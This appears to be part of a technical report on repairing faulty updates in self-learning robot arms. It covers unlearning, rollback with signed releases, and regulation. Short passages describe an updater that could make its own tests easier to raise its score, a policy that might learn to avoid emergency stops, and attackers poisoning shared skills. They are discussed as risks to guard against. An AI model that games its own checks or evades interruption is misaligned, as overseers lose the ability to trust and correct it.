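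Compensation can replace a mug or pay for treatment, but the person claiming it needs evidence that connects the harm to the update. Chen and colleagues propose a dispute process in which the operator freezes or restricts the suspect item, considers the user's evidence, reviews the repairs and gives the user a record of the outcome. They found that few systems offer the full process.

The team may be able to cancel other actions, such as an automatic order for new mugs. It should first check whether the order went through, because repeating a request after a lost connection could place a second order. Chen and colleagues describe AID-Guard, a system for software agents that allows a retry only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect.

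### How far the bad experience spreads

Before deleting anything, the team should set the affected items aside and save their lineage. Chen and colleagues recommend this order because a hasty deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find other affected items.

Suppose arm 6 has 1,000 training episodes, 600 from before update 7 added the skill and 400 from the 20 days after. A lineage query finds the 90 episodes in which the skill ran and the four updates that trained on them. The other 310 recent episodes never called the skill, but policies trained on those 90 collected many of them. By update 9, the policy may squeeze handles hard even without calling the skill. "Clean data" can therefore mean the 910 episodes in which the skill didn't run or only the 600 from before it existed.

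The 90 episodes still have some value if the arm recorded finger force. A program can then pick out the hard squeezes, and a person can review the doubtful ones. Reviewing all 90 would take three hours at two minutes each. The hard squeezes, labelled as failures, can teach a critic that squeezing hard is a bad action, but the policy shouldn't imitate them. Without force recordings, it's safer to leave out all 90 episodes, because video won't show which squeezes were too hard.

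The detector that missed the cracks also labelled the other 910 episodes. Luo and colleagues suggest testing a new evaluator against current outcomes and then using it to relabel the stored data. For arm 6, that means adding a damage check and applying it to old recordings that contain enough information.

### Three ways to repair the later updates

Removing the skill from the library leaves updates 8 to 11 in place. The team can revert everything from update 7 onwards, retrain from clean data, or try to remove only the influence of the 90 episodes.

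| Remedy | Cost | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Revert updates 7 to 11 | Minutes to restore version 6, plus a short test; the arm loses what updates 8 to 11 added | Whether version 6 suits the present hardware |
| Retrain from version 6 | A training run, at least 1,284 test attempts, and the loss of 90 to 400 episodes | Whether the remaining episodes carry the fault |
| Remove the one influence | A shorter training run and the same tests | Whether the habit is gone or only suppressed, and what else changed |

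The number of test attempts comes from Ma and Wu's formula. A twelfth candidate needs at least 214 pairs of trials for each of three comparisons, even if no outcome differs within a pair. That makes 1,284 attempts, or about 21 hours at one a minute. At 20 mugs a day, replacing the lost episodes would take five to 20 days.

Reverting to version 6 is the best first step because it's quick and stops the arm from collecting more bad experience. Retraining can follow while version 6 does the work. There is some evidence against repairing version 11 instead, even though it has learned the most.

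In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that must check permissions before acting. They took 42 programs that had failed and asked language models to repair them, starting either from the failed program or from the original correct one. Repairs that started from the original program restored safety more often, although the advantage varied between models. The programs were short, so the result applies to a policy's weights only by analogy.

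The same experiments revealed a problem with the usual admission gate, which keeps the current program when it rejects a proposed repair. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. Keeping the current program was unsafe in every case, while returning to the original was safe in every case. Once the team knows that version 11 is harmful, the gate must not put it back in service when it rejects a repair.

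### Removing one influence from a policy

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In the strictest sense, if A is the training procedure, D the data, S the part to remove and U the unlearning procedure, then

U(A(D), S) should have the same distribution as A(D without S)

Exact methods meet this standard by structuring training so that data can be removed later. SISA, a method from 2021, splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs, so removing an episode means retraining only one model. It would be too late to use SISA for update 7, because the data has to be split before training. Combining outputs is also awkward for a robot, because if one model reaches left of a mug and another reaches right, the average of the two hits the mug.

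The formula also assumes that the rest of D would have been the same without S, but when a robot collects its own data, what it learns from some episodes affects later ones. Arm 6's other recent episodes depend on what the policy learned from the 90, so even perfect unlearning of those 90 could leave part of their influence behind.

Approximate methods adjust the weights of the existing model. The simplest, gradient ascent, trains the policy to get worse at reproducing the unwanted actions, and this can ruin its other skills. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, add terms that protect those skills. Their method minimises, in simplified form,

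error on good episodes + a × change in visual features − b × error on bad episodes − c × distance from the old behaviour on bad episodes

The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. For arm 6, the bad episodes would be the hard squeezes. The method also uses a set of similar behaviors that the policy must keep, such as gentle regrasps after a slip. It adjusts the policy's vision first, then the link between vision and language, and finally the layers that choose actions.

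Ranjan and Polyzou tested their unlearning method on recorded trajectories from real robots and on a synthetic pushing benchmark. On the real recordings, it scored 93 for forgetting, the same as gradient ascent, but task success was 78%, compared with 40% for gradient ascent. They say the method does not provide certified erasure. Forgotten behaviour can also return when engineers store the weights with fewer bits to fit a robot's computer. The new method reduced this return by 55% relative to earlier ones, but the team should still test the compressed version that will run on the arm.

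Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) report a result from a physical robot in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They worked on policies that close the gripper on empty air and then move as if carrying and placing an object. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the policy's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose five features linked to this fault and five linked to success, then trained the policy to weaken the first five and strengthen the others.

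In simulation, success rose from 26% to 58% for one policy and from 41.9% to 54.3% for another. Gradient ascent cut the same two rates to 0% and 4.8%. On a physical Franka arm, the share of attempts that succeeded without the fault rose by 20 percentage points. That test had only 50 attempts across the two policies, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

On average, 89% of the runs and steps that had gone well before the unlearning still went well afterwards. Some of the other 11% may be due to chance, since outcomes vary even when an unchanged policy runs again. But the unlearning may also have damaged some skills, which an average success rate can hide, as it did the 17% of outcomes that Wang and Qi's updates changed. An unlearned policy therefore has to pass the admission gate like any other candidate.

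Lee and colleagues removed a recurring behaviour regardless of which data had caused it. That may be enough for arm 6, where the aim is to stop the hard squeeze. It wouldn't be enough if a resident asked the operator to remove the influence of a private video, because the policy could stop showing a behaviour and still retain information from the video. For arm 6, retraining from version 6 is still the better choice if the team has the data. Unlearning makes more sense when the old data are gone or retraining costs too much.

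### Recalling the skill from other robots

The team must also remove the skill from arms 2 and 9, relabel the episodes those arms collected with it, and check the updates trained on those episodes. A search by hash finds only exact copies, so it would miss the skill if arm 9's software had merged it with an older one. The lineage graph therefore needs an arrow from each imported skill to every edited version. Because some arrows may be missing, the team should also make a test mug slip in the grip of each of the ten arms and measure how hard the arm squeezes.

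An arm that is switched off during the recall may bring the skill back when it reconnects. The shared library should therefore refuse the withdrawn version and its known copies, and the recall should stay open until every arm has confirmed the removal and passed the slip test. Chen and colleagues' SafeEvolve, a method for software agents, rewrites unsafe instructions in a skill and retires skills that keep causing harm. In its tests, no agent retrieved a retired skill, which shows that withdrawal can work, but the tests did not cover everything derived from the skill.

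Recall is harder if the robots pool what they learn in a shared policy. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own data and sends only the change in its weights to a server. With ten arms, one round might be

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀)/10

where Δ₆ is arm 6's contribution. If the server has kept Δ₆, it can subtract Δ₆/10 and correct that round. But in the next round all ten arms train from weights that include Δ₆, so their contributions depend on it too. Exact recovery means returning to the weights from before the first bad contribution and repeating every later round without it. The server could instead estimate what the other arms would have sent, which saves robot time but leaves the same doubt as approximate unlearning. The arithmetic is the same whether the bad contribution was an accident or deliberate poisoning.

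The strongest recent results on poisoned contributions are about keeping them out. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues review, software agents built skills from 30 task records, three of them supplied by an attacker. A rule that required support from varied sources blocked all 25 candidate skills that rested on a single group of records. The rule accepted the grouping of records without checking it, and colluding attackers could imitate varied sources. The experiment did not involve robot policies, and it doesn't show how to repair a shared model after it has learned from a bad contribution.

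### Checking that the fault stays gone

A fault can seem to have disappeared because nothing has triggered it. Arm 6 used the skill in 90 of 400 episodes, so 40 ordinary trials would include about nine slips. If a repaired policy still squeezed too hard after one slip in ten, there would be a 39% chance of not seeing the fault in those trials. The team should therefore make the mugs slip on purpose. As when testing an evaluator, 59 slips in a row without the fault would put its rate below 5% of slips, at 95% confidence.

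The old scores of updates 8 to 11 can also lead to the wrong choice, because they came from the detector that missed the cracks. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when a change in the permission rules made some tested programs unsafe. Choosing by the old scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although the archive in each of those runs also contained a correct one. When they rescored the archives and let the agents continue editing, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the original tests, but three of these programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

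That experiment is useful because it continued after the repair, and Chen and colleagues found that few studies do this. Further learning can bring a fault back. Luo and colleagues cite simulations in which robot policies seemed to have forgotten skills but quickly recovered them when training resumed. An unlearned bad habit might return in the same way. Clean data may not be enough to prevent this, and it wasn't enough in the security-certificate experiment that Pu and colleagues describe.

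The team should therefore repeat the slip test after each of the next few updates. Chen and colleagues recommend that a claim of recovery list which descendants the team repaired and tested, and which it couldn't reach. For arm 6, the list should cover the 90 episodes, updates 8 to 11, the copies on arms 2 and 9, and everything trained from those copies. If arm 9 is away for service, its entry should stay open until someone has tested the arm.

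## Protecting the records and the power to revert

The team can recall the handle-gripping skill from arms 2 and 9 only if the lineage graph still lists their copies, and it can return arm 6 to version 6 only if the stored files are intact. Carelessness, or a person or program with the wrong permissions, can damage the graph or the files.

Training data can be wrong even if nobody alters the records. Luo and colleagues distinguish changes to an evaluator from changes to its inputs. Editing the grasp detector changes the evaluator. Moving a camera so that a slipping mug is out of view changes the input, and the arm then stores a slip as a success even though the detector's code is unchanged.

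Someone could forge an approval or delete the entry that names who approved a bad update. An updater that can write to the folder holding its own tests may make those tests easier because easier tests raise its score.

An attacker who can't write new software for an arm may still be able to make it install an old release with a known weakness. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, calls this a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker hides newer releases to keep a device on outdated software. For example, arm 6 would keep cracking mugs if someone blocked the order to withdraw its skill. No specification can stop someone from cutting the connection, but TUF's signed files expire, so a device can at least report that its information is out of date. The team has to decide beforehand whether the arm then stops, slows down or carries on.

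TUF and similar specifications cover software that people write and release. Applying them to arms that retrain themselves is an extrapolation.

### From a hash to a log

If the provenance record for grasp-13 contains the hash of its weights file, the team can recompute the hash and compare the two before restoring the file. Changing even one weight would change the hash. But someone who can edit both the file and the record can replace the recorded hash too.

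A digital signature prevents this. The approver has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which every arm can hold. Signing and checking take three steps:

1. Software computes a hash of the whole record, including the hash of the weights file.
2. The approver's device uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature.
3. Before installing the file, the arm recomputes both hashes and uses the public key to check that the signature fits the record.

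Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the check, though anyone can run it. A team can also require several signatures. In The Update Framework, each signing role has a threshold for the number of signatures needed, and each key counts only once towards it. If three people each hold a key and any two must sign, a thief needs two keys. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all three keys were on one laptop, the chance that at least two are stolen that year is about 0.03%.

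Signatures protect individual records, but deleting a whole record leaves the other signatures valid. An append-only log makes deletions visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

The log is a hash chain, so changing record 40 of 60 changes the hash of that record and every later one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The logging software should send the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate computer, perhaps every hour. The team can then detect later changes to any entry covered by the last copy, but not to entries added since.

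An operator can honor a resident's request to delete a video without breaking an append-only log if the log holds only the video's hash, since deleting the video then leaves the chain intact. Qin and colleagues argue that the log should also record the deletion in a signed entry, because removing the evidence of a bad rule without a record would leave a gap where investigators most need the history.

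### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows whose key was used to approve an update, but not whether the update is good. Arm 6's handle-gripping skill could have had a valid signature at every stage, because the detector reported success and the approver believed it. Uptane, which adapts TUF to road vehicles, explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package from the threats it covers.

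A signed record can also contain a false statement. If an outside company runs the language model that selects the training episodes, the entry for the model's version is only the company's label. Signing the entry prevents later edits but doesn't confirm which model ran.

The keys also need protection. TUF keeps most of them offline, including the root keys, which determine which other keys a device should trust. One key stays online so that an automated process can regularly confirm which release is current, but that key can't approve new files. If attackers steal enough root keys to meet the threshold, TUF advises assuming that they have already installed malware on the affected machines.

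### Refusing old versions and still going back

A device that follows the Update Framework compares the version numbers of signed lists, not the ages of the files they name, so a new list can restore an old file. Suppose arm 3's current list is number 57 and names grasp-14. If an attacker resends list 52, with its genuine signature and the hash of grasp-11, the arm rejects it because 52 is lower than 57. To restore grasp-13, the team signs list 58 with grasp-13's hash and issues new versions of the two smaller files that identify the current list. The arm then accepts list 58 and installs the old weights.

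An attacker could also raise the numbers so high that every genuine list looks old. TUF's remedy is to replace the keys for the two smaller files. The device then discards its stored copies and accepts new ones.

Anyone who steals the keys for the lists could issue list 58 too, so Uptane divides the power to choose software between two repositories. The Director repository is online and automatically selects the software for each computer in a car. People control the Image repository and sign its descriptions of the software with offline keys. The car's main computer installs software only if the descriptions from both repositories match. Each piece of software also has a release counter, and the car rejects any version with a lower counter than the one it has. An attacker who takes over the Director can issue new instructions but can't raise the counter of an old version. Uptane assumes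 that nobody takes over both repositories at once.

The same counter can block a legitimate revert. Uptane's *Best Practices* describes two ways to avoid this. A manufacturer can keep the counter the same for every release, so that any version can replace any other, but Uptane advises against this because an attacker who controls the Director could then install any of them. Uptane prefers raising the counter whenever it is critical that older versions not be reinstalled. If the manufacturer later wants to bring one back, people use the offline keys to give it a higher counter.

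The Uptane standard describes a counter that rises with every new version. For a robot that retrains every night, that would make each revert wait for someone to fetch the offline keys. Raising the counter only for security and safety fixes keeps most reverts quick, as in this invented history for arm 3:

| Bundle | Counter | What changed | Can the arm return to it from grasp-14? |
|---|---|---|---|
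| grasp-11 | 3 | Retrained policy; network software has a security hole | No |
| grasp-12 | 4 | Repaired network software | Yes |
| grasp-13 | 4 | Retrained policy | Yes |
| grasp-14 | 4 | Retrained policy | In service |

If the team needs grasp-11's way of grasping, raising that bundle's counter to 4 would also bring back the security hole. It's safer to combine grasp-11's weights with the repaired network software, test them together and sign the result as a new bundle.

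If grasp-14 proves harmful and the team returns to grasp-13, a mistake or an attack at the Director could reinstall grasp-14, because its counter in the table is no lower than grasp-13's. The team can prevent this by signing grasp-13 again with counter 5. The arm will then refuse grasp-14, and also grasp-12 until someone re-signs it.

### Raising the counter too early or too often

In *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, Ban describes a similar counter in a design by the chip company Arm for small devices. The device can store the number in hardware that allows increases but never decreases, even after a power cut. If the device supports reverting, it raises the counter only after the new software has passed a health check. If it raised the counter earlier and the new software then failed, it would reject the old version.

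The health check for a learned policy may be long, since a canary on one arm needs about six days to reveal a ten-point fall in success. If a security fix is bundled with a new policy, the team can either raise the counter at once and lose the easy way to revert, or wait six days and leave the old vulnerability open to attackers. Releasing the fix separately, with the policy unchanged, avoids most of this problem because a much shorter test is enough.

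Hardware counters can also run out. Nordic Semiconductor's *Downgrade protection* notes that the company's counter allows a limited number of updates. A counter with room for 100 increases would last just over three months if the team raised it every night, but 25 years if they raised it only for four security fixes a year.

Some designs instead limit when a system can revert. Apertis, a Linux system for embedded devices, once recommended allowing a rollback only between installing an upgrade and confirming that it worked. A later edit replaced that rule with a general warning to be careful about the conditions for a rollback. The old rule would work poorly for a robot because a fault like arm 6's can take weeks to notice.

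If a robot arm has no network connection, the means to revert its software must be prepared in advance. In the support thread *Ability to Downgrade with Offline Updates*, a customer inserted a card with the previous version, but the device did not install it. The customer was advised to build a new offline package containing that version.

The protection can also fail because of a programming error. Enginsight republishes a 2022 vulnerability record for go-tuf, software that implements TUF. When go-tuf checked most kinds of signed file, it compared the new version number with zero instead of the last trusted number, so every file passed this check. A rollback drill should therefore include both a properly authorised revert and an attempt to give the arm an outdated list, which it should refuse.

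A revert may also involve several computers, such as one for the arm and one for the camera. Uptane doesn't guarantee that they all switch together. One method it suggests has a coordinator check that every computer is ready before ordering any of them to switch. Each computer then needs enough storage to keep its old version. Uptane also recommends copying every stored file and its hash to a separate offline system, so that people can detect damage to the main store and recover from it.

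### Keeping proposal, judgment and control apart

Signed releases offer little protection if the software that writes updates can also use the signing key. Luo and colleagues recommend that no modifiable component both propose and judge a change. The updater gets only the permissions its current experiment needs. An independently controlled service keeps the emergency stop, the workspace limits, the safety-critical calibration and the power to approve a release.

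For arm 3, the division might look like this:

| Item | What the updater may do | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Read them | The operator, who logs every deletion |
| Held-out tests and detector | Submit a candidate and receive a verdict | The test engineer |
| Emergency stop and force limit | Nothing | The safety engineer |
| Stored versions | Copy one as a starting point | The release service, which can't overwrite them |
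| Log | Add entries | The logging service, which copies its latest hash elsewhere |
| Signing keys | Request a signature | The approvers |

The updater shouldn't be able to delete stored versions, even to free disk space, because it might remove the only one from before a fault. The same people can still propose, approve, run and judge a change, as they might in a small team. Luo and colleagues allow this provided that the steps don't all depend on one component that an update can alter, or on one unprotected signal.

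Write-protecting the detector prevents edits to its code but doesn't help when the camera misses a slip. The arm needs a second measurement, such as finger force, that the updater can't change. Testing a replacement detector on labels it helped to choose would be circular, so the team needs fresh physical trials, protected sensor readings or a person's judgment.

An independent emergency stop can still affect what the policy learns. If the arm earns a reward only for finished jobs, it misses a reward each time someone stops it, so training may favour behaviour that makes people less likely to stop it. Luo and colleagues cite work by Orseau and Armstrong (2016) on learning methods that don't teach a policy to seek or avoid interruptions. Q-learning already has this property, and a related method called Sarsa can be modified to have it. Whichever method a team uses, if stops become less frequent,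 it should check that the arm is also dropping fewer mugs.

### An identity that survives learning

A signed list identifies a release, but Qin and colleagues argue in *Governable Individuals* that a robot which keeps learning also needs an identity that lasts across versions. They call a robot with such an identity a governable individual. The identity is a hash of a statement of what the robot may do. The statement covers the robot's purpose, prohibited actions, authority, capabilities, memory format and permitted bodies, as well as who may update it and how to audit it. Retraining leaves the hash unchanged because the weights are not part of the statement.

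Arm 3's statement might allow it to handle crockery in one kitchen, using its present gripper and at most 15 newtons of force. Software between the policy and the motors would check the effect of every proposed action against the statement. The arm could learn a better grasp within those limits, and the change would be recorded in a signed log without altering the arm's identity. The operator would have to sign a new statement for a different gripper, a new language model supplier or a skill that needs 20 newtons, and the new statement would change the arm's identity on a public append-only log.

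The case for this scheme is that permission can outlast the circumstances in which someone gave it. An operator approves a robot for what it can do on delivery, and the robot later acquires abilities that nobody considered. A supplier can also replace a model without changing its name, although Qin and colleagues know of no documented robotics incident of this kind. Months of good behaviour show only what the robot did, so they wouldn't prove that its permissions had stayed the same.

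Qin and colleagues also tested two simpler alternatives. When they taught small language models an operator's rule, the models mainly became more cautious in general. The rule made no difference to two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which already made reasonable choices. The second alternative was to detect a replaced model by questioning it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash come from different companies but gave identical answers to all 24 questions, so this test could not have revealed a swap between them. A longer test might separate them, but no fixed set of questions can reveal differences it doesn't cover.

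### The check on which the proposal depends

The statement of authority limits the robot only if the software can tell what each action will do. Qin and colleagues tried 32 disguised forbidden actions in a software environment. Checking actions by name let through 75% of them, while checking their text or fixed file paths let through 50% and 25%. A tracer that followed what each action touched as it ran let through none. Even if the 32 had been a random sample, the tracer's true failure rate could still be almost 9%, at 95% confidence, and a real attacker would look for the cases it misses.

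Qin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the check is sound, meaning that it never passes an action whose effect lies outside the permitted limits. No check can determine the effects of every possible program, so they propose restricting the robot to types of action that software can analyze.

The test involved no robot, and physical effects are harder to trace than file operations. A program can compare a commanded force with a 15-newton limit, but it needs reliable sensors to detect whether the gripper is closing on a mug or a hand. Such a check can easily rely on false information, as the simulated safety filter did when it treated the arm's position as zero. Even a check with accurate information would not have stopped arm 6's hard squeezes, because they stayed within the force limit.

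Two details of the proposal also need settling. It requires a signature to expand a robot's list of capabilities, yet it lets the robot add skills without one if their effects stay within the limits. Qin and colleagues treat a newly registered skill name as a change of identity in ICAN-DEPLOY, the canary system from an overlapping team. The proposal also allows a rollback to restore an earlier signed statement. That could bring back a force limit that the operator has since lowered, so such a rollback should require a new signature.

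Qin and colleagues built AEROS, the research system they present as a working example of the scheme, and the test figures come from their own companion report. They disclose this and ask readers to weigh the examples with it in mind, although the paper's formal declaration lists no competing interests. The tracer is separate from AEROS, and Qin and colleagues know of no demonstration that takes one robot through the whole scheme.

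### Compared with hashes and repeated attestation

A robot's identity could instead be a hash of its software, or it could depend on repeated attestation. In attestation, protected hardware measures the running software and signs the result for another computer to check.

| Basis of identity | After overnight retraining | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the files | A new identity | Exactly which files the team approved | What the new version may do |
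| Repeated attestation | A new signed measurement | What is running now | Whether this is still the robot that someone authorised |
| Statement of authority | The same identity | Which permissions applied, if the effect check is sound | Which weights are running, and how well they work |

Qin and colleagues object that a hash soon goes out of date. This objection is serious for a robot whose weights change continuously, but less so for arm 3, which changes in separate releases. If each signed record includes the parent's hash, the records show how grasp-14 descends from the version that the team first approved. A statement of authority specifies what grasp-14 is allowed to do, which these records don't, but like ICAN-DEPLOY's constant identity, it doesn't show which version was running. The fleet therefore still needs a hash for each release to trace faults and restore the right files.

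Qin and colleagues' scheme depends heavily on the operator's key and on the attention of the person using it. They warn that signing becomes a formality if requests come too often. If ten arms each made two requests a day, the operator would face 20 decisions daily and, if busy, may soon approve them unread. They suggest a lighter form of approval for routine changes within a range agreed beforehand, and a full signature for anything new. They leave open how many requests an operator can properly consider and who should oversee the operator.

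## What laws and standards require of robot updates

An operator's signature shows that someone in charge approved an update. The law may also require records that an inspector can read, a new risk assessment or a review by an outside body. Which of these it requires depends mainly on what kind of product the robot is.

The main law for robots in European factories is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems more broadly, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both laws in July. For road and farm vehicles, many countries apply the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of changes to a medical device before the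 manufacturer makes them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must record | Evidence for a change | A way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine | Changes to software and settings; versions of safety software, for five years | A risk assessment that covers the intended learning; a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | It must be "possible at all times to correct" a learning machine |
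| AI Act, for high-risk AI in products, from 2 August 2028 | Mainly the provider of the AI system | Automatic event logs, for at least six months | A new assessment after a substantial modification | Corrective action, by a method the provider chooses |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Vehicle manufacturers | The purpose, possible effects and testing of each update | Successful verification and validation | The previous version or a safe state, after a failed installation |
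| FDA change plans | Medical device manufacturers who choose to use one | The planned changes and how to test them | The tests in the authorised plan | The plan can include one |

### The mug arm in a factory

Suppose arm 3 moves to a factory in the EU and packs mugs beside human workers. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, and the Omnibus left that date unchanged. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which can be a company that builds an arm for its own use. The regulation exempts machines specially built for temporary laboratory research, as well as some household appliances, so a home version of the arm might come under other rules.

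The arm has to collect evidence of any changes, legitimate or not, to its software or configuration. It must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. Grasp-14 and a new camera offset therefore both need a log entry. A memory note is harder to classify, but if it changes what the arm does, it's safer to log it too.

The arm must keep a log of uploaded safety software versions and data about interventions for five years after each upload. Because the arm learns, it must also record how its software-based safety systems make decisions and keep that data for a year.

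Both logs are meant to show the authorities that the machine complies. To find out why an update failed, the team still needs a full provenance record, with training episodes and test results. The regulation requires a log of versions but doesn't mention stored copies, so an arm could have a perfect log and no earlier version to restore.

The regulation also prohibits the arm from acting beyond its defined task and movement space, whatever it learns. Neither the arm nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the intended learning.

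Grasp-14 probably fits within these limits if the manufacturer planned for nightly retraining and the arm keeps to the same speed, workspace and 15-newton force limit. A skill that raised its own limit to 20 newtons would not fit if the extra force could hurt someone. The regulation also specifically addresses machines that drop or throw what they hold. A policy that drops 30% of mugs instead of 20% could therefore be a safety problem, especially if the mugs land near people's feet.

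The rule that people must always be able to correct a learning machine comes closest to requiring rollback. Storing an earlier version is an obvious way to comply, but the text doesn't require it, and a manufacturer could argue that a repaired new version is enough.

### Who answers for a substantial modification

The Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" narrowly. The change must come after the machine has entered the market or service, must not be one the manufacturer foresaw or planned, and must create a hazard or increase a risk. The machine must also then need either guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

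Suppose the factory teaches arm 3 to carry pots of boiling water, a use the manufacturer never planned. Workers now need a light curtain, a sensor that stops the arm when someone reaches in. If connecting it requires changing the arm's safety controls, the factory has made a substantial modification. It then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the arm, including the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the safety requirements. If a lower speed setting were enough to remove the danger, the change would probably not be a substantial modification, but the factory would still have duties under workplace safety law.

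These duties fall on the person or company that carries out the modification, but it is unclear who that is when the arm retrains itself overnight. If the manufacturer designed the training procedure and set its limits, it probably planned the result. This is less clear if the factory widened those limits or supplied unusual training data, so the manufacturer and the factory should both record who set which limit.

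### When the update touches a safety function

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Slowing down when a person comes near fits this definition, but grasping a mug normally doesn't.

If a machine-learning detector performs that second job and keeps learning, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated for such work, in assessing it. When the detector is built into the arm, this requirement covers only the detector. If the manufacturer chooses to have the notified body examine a sample design, the manufacturer must report later changes that may affect compliance and obtain an addition to the certificate.

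Few teams could do that every night. A simpler design freezes the detector and lets only the grasping policy learn. It's less clear whether a detector that engineers trained once and then froze still has "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation's phrase for this category.

| Update to the factory arm | Does it touch a safety function? | What follows under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
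| Grasp-14, within the planned limits | No | The arm logs the change |
| A new camera offset | Only if the same camera helps to detect people | The arm logs it; if it affects detection, the manufacturer checks the safety function again |
| A force limit raised from 15 to 20 newtons | Yes, if the limit protects people | The arm may not make the change itself if it could create a hazard; the manufacturer has to reassess the risk |
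| A retrained detector that slows the arm near people | Yes | A notified body takes part; the arm logs the version for five years and keeps decision data for one |

An update can also weaken a safety function without changing it. As in the earlier braking example, a policy that moves the arm faster can make a monitor's fixed stopping margin too small. The team therefore has to check whether a new grasping policy meets the assumptions behind each safety function.

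### What the technical standards add

The law sets aims, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. If a machine follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements that standard covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers in May to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear.

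The central standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which was last revised in 2025. Engineers also use ISO 13849-1 for the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. It calls for an impact analysis after a change to safety software, control over who can make changes, and a documented history of them. A team could do this for a force monitor revised twice a year, but would struggle with a network that changes every night.

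Changes to the tools that build the software matter too. Van der Zwaan (2026) warns that compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, may alter numerical behaviour in ways not visible in the application. His company, Solid Sands, sells compiler tests and so benefits from this advice, but the risk is real. Engineers who rebuild an unchanged force monitor with a new compiler should test the result and log it as a new version.

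### What the AI Act requires after the Omnibus

The AI Act's main technical duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess it. Under the Omnibus, software used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A grasping policy could therefore be a safety component if a dropped load might injure someone. It would still not normally be high-risk, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't require an outside body to assess it.

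Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act. High-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. The Act's definition of a substantial modification differs from the one for machinery and covers a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

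These rules no longer apply directly to the factory arm. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, moved machinery to a list of products governed mainly by their own laws. The European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements apply, learning arms come under the regulation's existing ones.

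The Commission must carry over the AI Act's rules on logging, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The article on changes determined in advance is not on the list. This omission may make little difference, because the machinery definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. But the AI Act also requires the provider to document those changes at the initial assessment. A manufacturer of robot arms that learn would be wise to do the same, because it may later have to prove what it planned.

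Surgical robots are medical devices, and high-risk ones remain directly subject to the AI Act. The Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk rules for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A robot that keeps modifying itself could therefore lose this exemption, although the Omnibus doesn't specify how much learning would count as a significant design change.

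### Approving a range of changes in advance

The FDA's system is a useful model for writing such changes down. Under its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can include a change plan in its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it covers without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

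According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA has no authority over a mug-packing arm, but a similar plan for one might look like this, with invented values:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the mug arm |
|---|---|
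| Planned changes | New grasping weights for mugs of up to 0.5 kilograms; same gripper and camera; at most 15 newtons and 0.5 metres per second |
| Method | A fixed list of training episodes; fresh paired trials that show a gain of at least 5 points on mugs and no loss of more than 5 points on any old skill; then six days on one arm |
| Impact | More drops as gripper pads wear, so staff check the pads weekly; new paths near people, so a separate monitor limits speed and position |

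Grasp-14 would not have qualified because its trials did not show a gain of at least 5 points. The shift engineer could still adopt it on one arm because the gate was the company's own rule. If a regulator had made passing the gate a condition of authorising the update, that decision would have fallen outside the plan and needed separate approval.

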